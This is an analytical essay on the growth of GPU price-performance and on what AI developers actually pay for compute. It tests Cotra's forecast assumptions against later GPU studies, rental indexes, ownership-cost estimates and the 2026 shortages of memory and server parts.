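Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. They collected specifications for 102 data center GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025, and found launch prices for 68 of them. They fitted an exponential trend to speed per dollar, giving each GPU equal weight regardless of sales.

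Speed per dollar grew by 40.8% a year at 16-bit precision, doubling every 2.0 years, and by 31.3% a year at 32-bit precision, doubling every 2.5 years. These figures use nominal dollars. Adjusting for inflation, which averaged about 2.5% a year over the period, would shorten the doubling times to about 1.9 and 2.3 years.

Speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed because prices rose too. Speed at 16 bits grew by 62.3% a year and launch prices by 14.8%, so speed per dollar grew by about 41% a year (1.623 ÷ 1.148 ≈ 1.41). Among the fastest GPUs of each year, prices grew by 22.7% a year, and speed per dollar grew two or three percentage points more slowly than in the full set. A forecast about the largest training runs should probably use the lower rate, since developers want the newest flagships in very large numbers.

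The 16-bit series mixes number formats. Nvidia's GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use the GPUs' 32-bit speeds for earlier years. The trend therefore includes one-time gains from the switch to 16 bits and, a year later, from the introduction of Tensor Cores, both of which sped up neural network training.

The 32-bit series has a similar jump. From 2020 on, it uses Tensor Core speeds in TF32, a format that covers the same range of values as an ordinary 32-bit number but is only about as precise as a 16-bit one. An A100 performs 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second and 156 trillion in TF32. Nearly all of the A100's improvement over the V100 in this series therefore comes from counting TF32 as 32-bit.

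Del Sozzo and colleagues defend this treatment by arguing that ordinary cores and Tensor Cores compete for space on the same chip. If Nvidia gives up one kind of arithmetic to speed up another, only the combined trend shows what customers gained. They criticize earlier work by Epoch AI for tracking the two separately and for giving rarely used chips the same weight as Nvidia's main products. According to their comparison, the earlier work found that speed per dollar grew 30% a year at both 16 and 32 bits, doubling every 2.6 years.

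Their argument is convincing as a description of the past, since a developer who replaced a P100 with a V100 did get several times as much useful computation per dollar. For a forecast, though, separating the two kinds of cores is more useful because it shows how fast each kind improved after its introduction. Projecting the combined rate forward assumes that engineers will keep finding improvements as large as Tensor Cores.

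Launch prices are the weakest part of the data. Nvidia rarely publishes official prices for its best GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own prices, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave out a third of the GPUs. They also used peak speeds at a clock rate that the chips cannot sustain for long, which affects the trend only if newer chips fall further short of their peaks than older ones.

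### Why the measured rates differ

Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs released through 2021 gave almost the same rate as Cotra assumed. Newer studies give different rates mostly because they measure something else.

| Measurement | Period | What counts as performance | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 24 chips weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | speed × bits | 1.7 |
| The same data, first and last quarters only | 2023–2025 | speed × bits | 2.1 |
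| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed, 32-bit before 2016 | 2.0 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 32-bit speed, TF32 from 2020 | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, across chip generations | early 2010s onward | computation per dollar | about 2.5 |

The last row comes from the Epoch AI overview, in which Epoch AI reports that Blackwell continues the 2.5-year pattern. Epoch AI published two quite different rates in 2026, and both can be right. The slower rate describes more than a decade of chip generations, while the faster one describes what buyers got in three years that happened to include a very good generation. The longer record deserves more weight in a forecast that runs for decades.

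The overview also gives an example that seems to contradict its own trend. An H100 cost six times as much as a P100 but performed 17 times as much computation per dollar, which over six years is a doubling every 1.5 years. For both figures to be right, the H100 has to be about 100 times as fast. At 16 bits it is only about 50 times as fast, so the example seems to compare 8-bit speed on the H100 with 16-bit speed on the P100. The comparison also includes the gain from the introduction of Tensor Cores. A forecast based on this one pair of chips would be far more optimistic than one based on the overview's general trend.

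Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's flagship chips has had some of the slowest improvement in price-performance. A GB300 performs about 80 trillion of these operations per second, four times as many as an A100, but costs more than three times as much. After inflation, performance per dollar rose only about 1.5-fold in five years, which is equivalent to doubling every nine years.

The 32-bit chart from Our World in Data is therefore a poor test of Cotra's forecast for the 2020s, even though it includes only GPUs used to train notable AI models or designed for machine learning.

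The economist Martin Baily and colleagues also used 32-bit speeds, taken from a public database that mixes gaming and data-center GPUs. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Baily's team found that the price of a given speed fell by about 24% a year. If that is an ordinary percentage, speed per dollar grew by 32% a year, the same as Cotra's assumption. If it is a change in logarithms, growth was 27% a year and the doubling time was 2.9 years. These results are close to Del Sozzo and colleagues' own findings on speed per dollar at 32 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues stress how much the two studies differ, because they found much faster growth in both speed and price, but those differences largely cancel out when speed is divided by price.

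### The report card on Davidson's model

In a February 2026 retrospective published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared the hardware assumption with the forecast's other inputs. He relied on John Crox's 2025 evaluation, which he called a report card, of Tom Davidson's takeoff model, an extension of Cotra's approach. Alexander divided the yearly growth in effective compute into four parts and concluded that Cotra and Davidson did well on spending and FLOP per dollar, but left out the length of training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress.

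Cotra's good grade on hardware is fair. The estimates available to Crox put growth in hardware efficiency at 35% to 60% a year, and he used 35% in his central projection. Cotra's 32% is just below that range. Over five years, 35% growth gives 4.5 times as much computation per dollar, compared with four times at her rate, so her forecast would have been about five months behind. Even at the 49% that Epoch AI later measured, computation per dollar would be 7.3 times as high after five years, less than twice what she assumed.

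The grade is harder to justify for Davidson's model, which calculates hardware progress from research effort instead of assuming a fixed rate. Crox found that hardware efficiency grew very slowly under the model's original settings. He raised the growth rate of resources for hardware research from 1% to 14% a year before rerunning the model, so that the simulated progress would match the newer estimates. This was a large correction to an input that Alexander's summary treats as nearly right.

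One of Alexander's totals also looks wrong. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas it actually grew 10.7-fold. But 3.6 is also his figure for the actual growth in physical computation, which he multiplies by three for better algorithms to get 10.7. Crox puts the growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5-fold and actual growth at about 12-fold. Cotra's long-run assumptions give a similar result to Davidson's:

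**1.32 (hardware) × 1.41 (spending) × 1.3 (algorithms) ≈ 2.4**

Alexander may have copied the 3.6 from the wrong row, or he may have included the faster growth in spending that Cotra expected before 2025. If the lower figures are right, the two forecasts were off by more than he says. In either case, the hardware rate accounts for little of the error.

Crox also wrote in early 2025, soon after Blackwell chips went on sale, so his estimates could not include most of the improvement that Epoch AI measured that year. The report card therefore supports Cotra's rate for the first half of the decade, but it is little evidence of whether Blackwell was a lasting acceleration.

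### Chips from 2026

Published price-performance data do not yet answer that question. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on November 5, 2026, still gives growth of 49% a year since 2023. Its underlying series ends with the last quarter of 2025 because sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete. Epoch AI updated its database of chip sales later in November, but extending the series also requires prices for the new chips.

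A next-generation chip released two years after the GB200 would have to offer 1.7 times as much computation per dollar to stay on Cotra's path, and about 2.3 times as much to continue the 1.7-year trend. The comparison should use the same number format for both chips, because a chip with faster 4-bit arithmetic could appear to keep pace while costing just as much per 8-bit operation, as happened with the GB300.

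There are reasons to expect the slower rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue, because much of the recent progress came from lower precision and from joining several pieces of silicon into one GPU. They also warn that a shortage of memory chips is raising prices, which could slow AI development. Memory makes up about half the production cost of a B200, so higher memory prices could offset some of the gain from a faster processor.

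Peak speed may also become a less reliable measure of what a dollar buys. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak speed therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Running agents depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips, and training may not have benefited as much. But if newer systems also get closer to their peak speed in training, all the doubling times based on specifications will be somewhat too long.

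## Comparing the assumed price with what AI developers pay

Cotra's two starting values for 2025 were 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in the 2020 report and 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in the 2022 update. Which one was closer to what a developer got for its money depends on whether it rented or owned its chips, which chips it used, and the numerical precision it used for training.

### An H100 in 2025

An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16 bits. At 40% utilization, which is between Cotra's original one-third and her later one-half, a rent of $2 an hour gives

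**9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600 ÷ $2 ≈ 7.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.**

Two dollars was a normal price for a one-year commitment. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists contracts at $1.80 to $2.10 in the first half of 2025.

For owners, Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 that year at $26,000. Over four years at the same utilization, the chip performs about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.9 × 10¹⁸ per dollar of its price. The figure falls as the other costs come in:

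| Costs included | Cost per H100 | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | $26,000 | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chip and server | $42,600 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chip, server and network | $52,400 | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| All of these, plus power and building | $71,000 | 7.0 × 10¹⁷ |

The server and network rows use the average markups from Cottier and colleagues, 1.64 and 1.23. The last row uses a server share of 60% of the total, from Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data center. This row is the roughest of the four because the modeled data center uses newer chips.

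Spread over four years, $71,000 is $2.03 an hour, almost exactly the $2 rental price. A company renting out H100s at that price would take about four years to break even. Cottier and colleagues found that cloud prices were about twice the cost of ownership, but they used public cloud prices and left out the cost of the data center building.

The assumed hardware lifetime matters as much as any of the markups. Epoch AI's 2023 study of training costs assumed a lifetime of only two years, and using that assumption here would halve every figure for the chip alone. Two years now looks too short, since some customers have renewed H100 contracts through 2028.

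### Blackwell chips and 8-bit training

By the second quarter of 2025, most spending on AI chips was going to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $37,000 for a GB200, which performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits. Counting only the price of the chip, it provides 3.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar over four years.

The full cost of a GPU is easier to estimate from the cost of a whole data center. Epoch AI estimates that a large data center filled with GB200 systems costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment, including interest. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GPUs of a similar type, the GB300, or 480 per megawatt. At that density, each GPU costs $17,700 a year, or $2.02 an hour, and a dollar buys 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An hour on a GB200 therefore costs its owner about the same as an hour on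 an H100 and provides 2.5 times as many FLOP.

Epoch AI's base case spreads server costs over roughly five years. The annual cost rises to about $13 million per megawatt if the servers last three years and falls to about $7 million if they last seven. FLOP per dollar ranges from 1.2 × 10¹⁸ with the three-year life to 2.2 × 10¹⁸ with the seven-year life.

Small buyers pay more per GPU than large companies. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running language models on discarded GPUs, cites a retailer's quote of $600,000 for a system with eight B200s and networking, or $75,000 per GPU. Epoch AI's model implies about $44,000 per GPU for servers without networking. The retail price is 1.7 times as high, and part of the difference is due to networking. Cotra assumed a larger gap, with large companies getting a two- to threefold discount.

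Both chips run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The next table converts the results to Cotra's 2020 dollars, which raises each by about a quarter.

| Chip and costs included | 16 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| H100, rented at $2 an hour | 8.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| H100, owned, all costs | 8.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| H100, owned, chip only | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| GB200, owned, all costs | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ |
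| GB200, owned, chip only | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ |

The midpoint between Cotra's two values on a logarithmic scale is 1.2 × 10¹⁸. Her 2020 value was closer for developers who trained at 16 bits on H100s and paid the full cost, whether they rented or owned the chips. Her 2022 value was closer in every other case. The chip-only rows should get little weight, because Cotra's budget has to cover the whole computation. The 8-bit column is somewhat optimistic, since some of the arithmetic stays at 16 bits and real runs may not reach the same utilization.

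The forecast is about the largest developers, which in 2025 were moving to Blackwell chips and partly to 8-bit arithmetic. For them, 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar seems a reasonable single figure. It is five times Cotra's original value and about half her revised one, so she was right to raise her estimate but raised it too far.

The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024, 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, almost equals what a dollar of H100 rent bought, so it looks more accurate here than in Hadshar's comparison. But they were asked about retail prices, and measured by the H100's retail price, their forecast was still too low.

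### Three years of H100 rents

SemiAnalysis publishes two price series for the H100. One is a survey of contracts, shown here by the midpoint of its range. The other is a composite index that gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies, whose prices are higher.

| Period | One-year contract, per hour | Composite index, per hour | FLOP per dollar at the contract price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | – | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
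| Second half of 2023 | $2.98 | $6.62 | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.35 | $4.77 | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $2.00 | $3.91 | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.95 | $3.34 | 7.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $2.84 | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $2.80 | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ |

Some short-term rents went above $8 during the 2023 shortage, but the shortage had little visible effect on contract prices. Customers who could commit for a year paid less than half the composite price.

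Between late 2023 and July 2025, the composite index fell from $6.62 to $2.79. This rate, a halving every 1.4 years, was much faster than Cotra's trend, but only because supply had caught up with demand. Contracts cost the same in March 2026 as in the spring of 2024.

Prices for the autumn of 2026 are higher and vary more. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the H100's rental price had risen 22% in a month, according to figures from Ornn, a platform for trading computing time. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed rentals from smaller cloud companies with the median advertised rate. According to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, the cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price by 17% on October 1. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper about an AI research assistant, lists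 what two large clouds and a cheaper specialist, RunPod, charged in September.

| H100 price, autumn 2026 | Per hour | FLOP per dollar, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| RunPod, list price | $1.99–3.49 | 4.1–7.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Completed rentals, October 16 | $2.74 | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ornn, September 7 | $3.28 | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Median advertised rate, mid-October | $3.53 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Nebius, list price from October 1 | $4.50 | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |
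| Amazon and Microsoft, list price | $6.88 and $6.98 | 2.0–2.1 × 10¹⁷ |

The index of completed rentals is the best of these for a forecast, because it records what customers paid and gives larger deals more weight. In 2020 dollars, it gives about 6.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Cotra's original path gives 6.5 × 10¹⁷ for the same month, and her revised path gives 6.2 × 10¹⁸. A developer who rented H100s for 16-bit training in October 2026 therefore got almost exactly the price-performance she had predicted in 2020.

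### How scarcity separates price from design

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, even though newer chips were better value and many people had expected customers to switch to them. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand, especially from AI agents that carry out long tasks and from companies running open-weight models. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Some owners renewed H100 contracts at the rates agreed two or three years earlier.

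The composite index barely moved in those months. Cloud companies change their hourly list prices only occasionally, so when demand rises, the chips sell out before the price goes up. SemiAnalysis marks hourly H100 capacity as sold out from February 2026. Hardly anyone could have rented a chip at a list price that a forecaster took from that month.

Scarcity also changes the relative prices of different chips. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, and the B200 is 2.5 times as fast as either. The investor Tunguz reports that the B200's premium over the H200 fell to 28 cents an hour in November 2025, as new supply arrived, so renters briefly got the extra speed almost free. The premium later recovered to $1.80. By September 2026, Ornn's prices were $3.28 for an H100, $4.56 for an H200 and $6.75 for a B200. The B200 cost about twice as much as the H100, so it provided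 only about 20% more 16-bit FLOP per dollar. Renters paid 39% more for an H200 than for an H100, so they were paying for memory as well as arithmetic.

Blackwell rents kept rising. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $9.52 an hour for the B200 in late November, which may not be comparable with Ornn's prices. At that rate, a dollar buys 3.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at 16 bits, just over half of what it would have bought on a rented H100 in 2025.

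The shortage also affects owners. Under the depreciation formula of Cottier and colleagues, an H100 bought for $30,000 in early 2023 would have had an accounting cost of about $1 an hour three years later, including electricity. But an owner who used the chip for training gave up the $2.35 an hour it could have earned in rent, and that market rent was the economic cost of the computation. Under the formula, hardware loses 28% of its value in a year, whereas the rent an H100 could earn was rising.

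Long contracts partly protected the largest AI companies from rising GPU rental prices. SemiAnalysis says these companies dominate contracts of four to five years, often for tens of thousands of GPUs. A price agreed in 2025 still applies during a shortage in 2026, so their average cost probably rose much less than the market price for new rentals.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, the TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, Amazon's Trainium2 offers 4.4 times as much, and Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.3 times as much. Google specifies 918 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for the TPU v6e, 7% less than an H100, so Epoch AI's ratio implies a price of only about $4,100 per chip.

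That is what the chip costs Google, whereas the H100's $26,000 price includes Nvidia's profit. SemiAnalysis has estimated Nvidia's margin on the H100 at more than 85%. If so, an H100 costs at most $3,900 to produce, and at that cost it would score at least 6.7 on the same scale, more than the TPU. Nearly all of the TPU's apparent advantage therefore comes from counting Nvidia's profit in the H100's price.

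Google does save money, but only on the chip. If a TPU v6e needed the same $45,000 of servers, networking, power and building as an H100, its total cost would be $49,100 and a dollar would buy about 9.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a third more than on the H100. This probably understates Google's advantage, since part of the H100's server cost is also markup that Google can avoid. Dean estimated that other companies spent about 1.7 times as much as Google per unit of computing power in 2024, which is a plausible middle value. Epoch AI's price also leaves out what Google pays its own chip designers.

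An outside developer who rents TPUs pays Google's margin instead of Nvidia's and may save little. Google's internal cost matters for the forecast if Google is a likely candidate to train the first transformative system. Its chips are also becoming a larger part of the market. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments.

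### Memory and electricity in 2026

Memory chips became scarce because AI data centers wanted more of them than the three main manufacturers could make. Spending on components for AI chips rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of the increase to high-bandwidth memory. Ordinary server memory also became more expensive. The research firm TrendForce recorded a 64% rise in contract prices in the second half of 2025 and expected a further 270% rise in 2026, according to *最高45%！AI服务器签约后还要涨价，算力争夺战正在改写采购规则*, by the Chinese journalist 刘 (2026). Together, these increases would make memory six times as expensive in 18 months.

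Server makers passed the cost on, in some cases after customers had signed. Liu's article describes demands for 25% to 45% more on some existing orders. In one case, the trading firm XTX Markets had agreed to buy 1,680 servers from Dell for $549 million and paid about $5 million extra to fix the price. Dell then asked for another $62 million to $70 million, and XTX sued. *Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro Are Hiking AI Server Prices* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* report that quotes a source putting the general rise for GPU servers at 20% to 30% or more. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports that prices will rise again, by over 15% for many Nvidia-based systems shipped from early 2027.

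If servers make up 60% of ownership cost, a 25% to 45% increase in their price raises the total by 15% to 27%. A dollar then buys 13% to 21% less computation, which delays Cotra's price path by six to ten months. The loss is larger where hardware makes up more of the budget. *Wattlytics* (2026), a planning tool for research clusters, finds that each 1% increase in the price of an H100 reduces the work done per dollar of total cost by 0.76%.

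For a new Blackwell data center, a 25% increase in server prices lowers the earlier all-in figure from 1.8 × 10¹⁸ to about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar at 16-bit precision. In 2020 dollars, that is 2 × 10¹⁸, and the 8-bit figure is twice as high, at 4 × 10¹⁸. The 16-bit figure is now about midway, on a logarithmic scale, between Cotra's two paths for late 2026, and the 8-bit figure is still closer to the revised path. Newer chips such as Nvidia's Vera Rubin could provide more FLOP per dollar.

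Component costs explain only part of the increase. SemiAnalysis found that server makers raised prices by considerably more than their costs had risen. The higher prices also made some data center projects unprofitable, so operators delayed or abandoned them. This left fewer new GPUs to rent and pushed up rents for old ones, even though their memory had been bought years earlier.

Electricity explains little, if any, of the 65-cent rise in hourly H100 contract prices between October and March. Epoch AI's data center model uses an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71% and an overhead of 14% for cooling and power distribution. At those values, electricity for a one-gigawatt site costs about $590 million a year, or 14 cents an hour per Blackwell GPU. That is 7% of the site's total cost, close to the 9% that Cottier and colleagues found for earlier training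 runs. An H100 uses less electricity than a Blackwell GPU, so electricity would have had to become more than five times as expensive to account for the whole rise.

### When demand raises the price

Cotra's model projects spending and prices separately, which assumes that a developer can buy any amount of hardware without affecting its price. This is nearly true for one company in an ordinary year. The assumption fails when the whole industry increases its spending faster than chipmakers can expand production, because some of the extra money then goes into higher prices.

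The size of the error depends on how strongly supply responds. If a 1% higher price brings forth e% more computation, then

**computation bought is proportional to spending^(e ÷ (1 + e))**

With e = 1, doubling the industry's spending raises the price of computation by 41% and buys only 1.41 times as much. With e = 3, it buys 1.68 times as much. The model assumes that doubled spending buys twice as much computation, which happens only when supply responds very strongly.

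Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If FLOP per dollar also improved by Cotra's 32%, Anthropic would get 5.3 times as much computation after a year. If rents for the same chips instead rose 40%, it would get 2.9 times as much. Long contracts and newer hardware make the true figure higher than 2.9, but a model that treats spending and FLOP per dollar as independent trends can produce only the 5.3 figure.

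Buyers have so far accepted the higher prices. Ferreira (2026) reports in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* that financial firms paid the increases because the computing was valuable to them. SemiAnalysis argues that if AI tools return five to ten times their cost, rents could rise much higher before customers cut back. Better AI makes computation more expensive in the short run. A forecast of transformative AI implies that AI will become extremely valuable, so developers should least expect the price of computation to fall smoothly in the years just before that happens.

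Cotra's model caps spending on a single training run at 1% of US GDP, or about $300 billion in 2025 at that year's prices. Epoch AI's sales data put worldwide spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 at $60 billion, or $240 billion a year, so one run at the cap would have cost more than a year of chip sales at that rate. The model does not reach the cap until the 2040s, when the industry will presumably be much larger, but a faster rise in spending would run into this limit sooner.

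A surge in spending tends to raise chip prices for a year or two but may lower them after that, because high prices fund new factories and more chip research. Supply also kept growing during the shortage. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Because the effect of spending on price can change over time, no single correlation between them is right for the whole forecast.

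For the next few years, though, very fast growth in spending together with unusually cheap computation is less likely than either assumption suggests alone. The most aggressive tournament inputs combine the two. A forecaster can reduce the error by pairing each year's spending with prices from the same year, and by checking that chipmakers could produce as many chips as the budget is supposed to buy.
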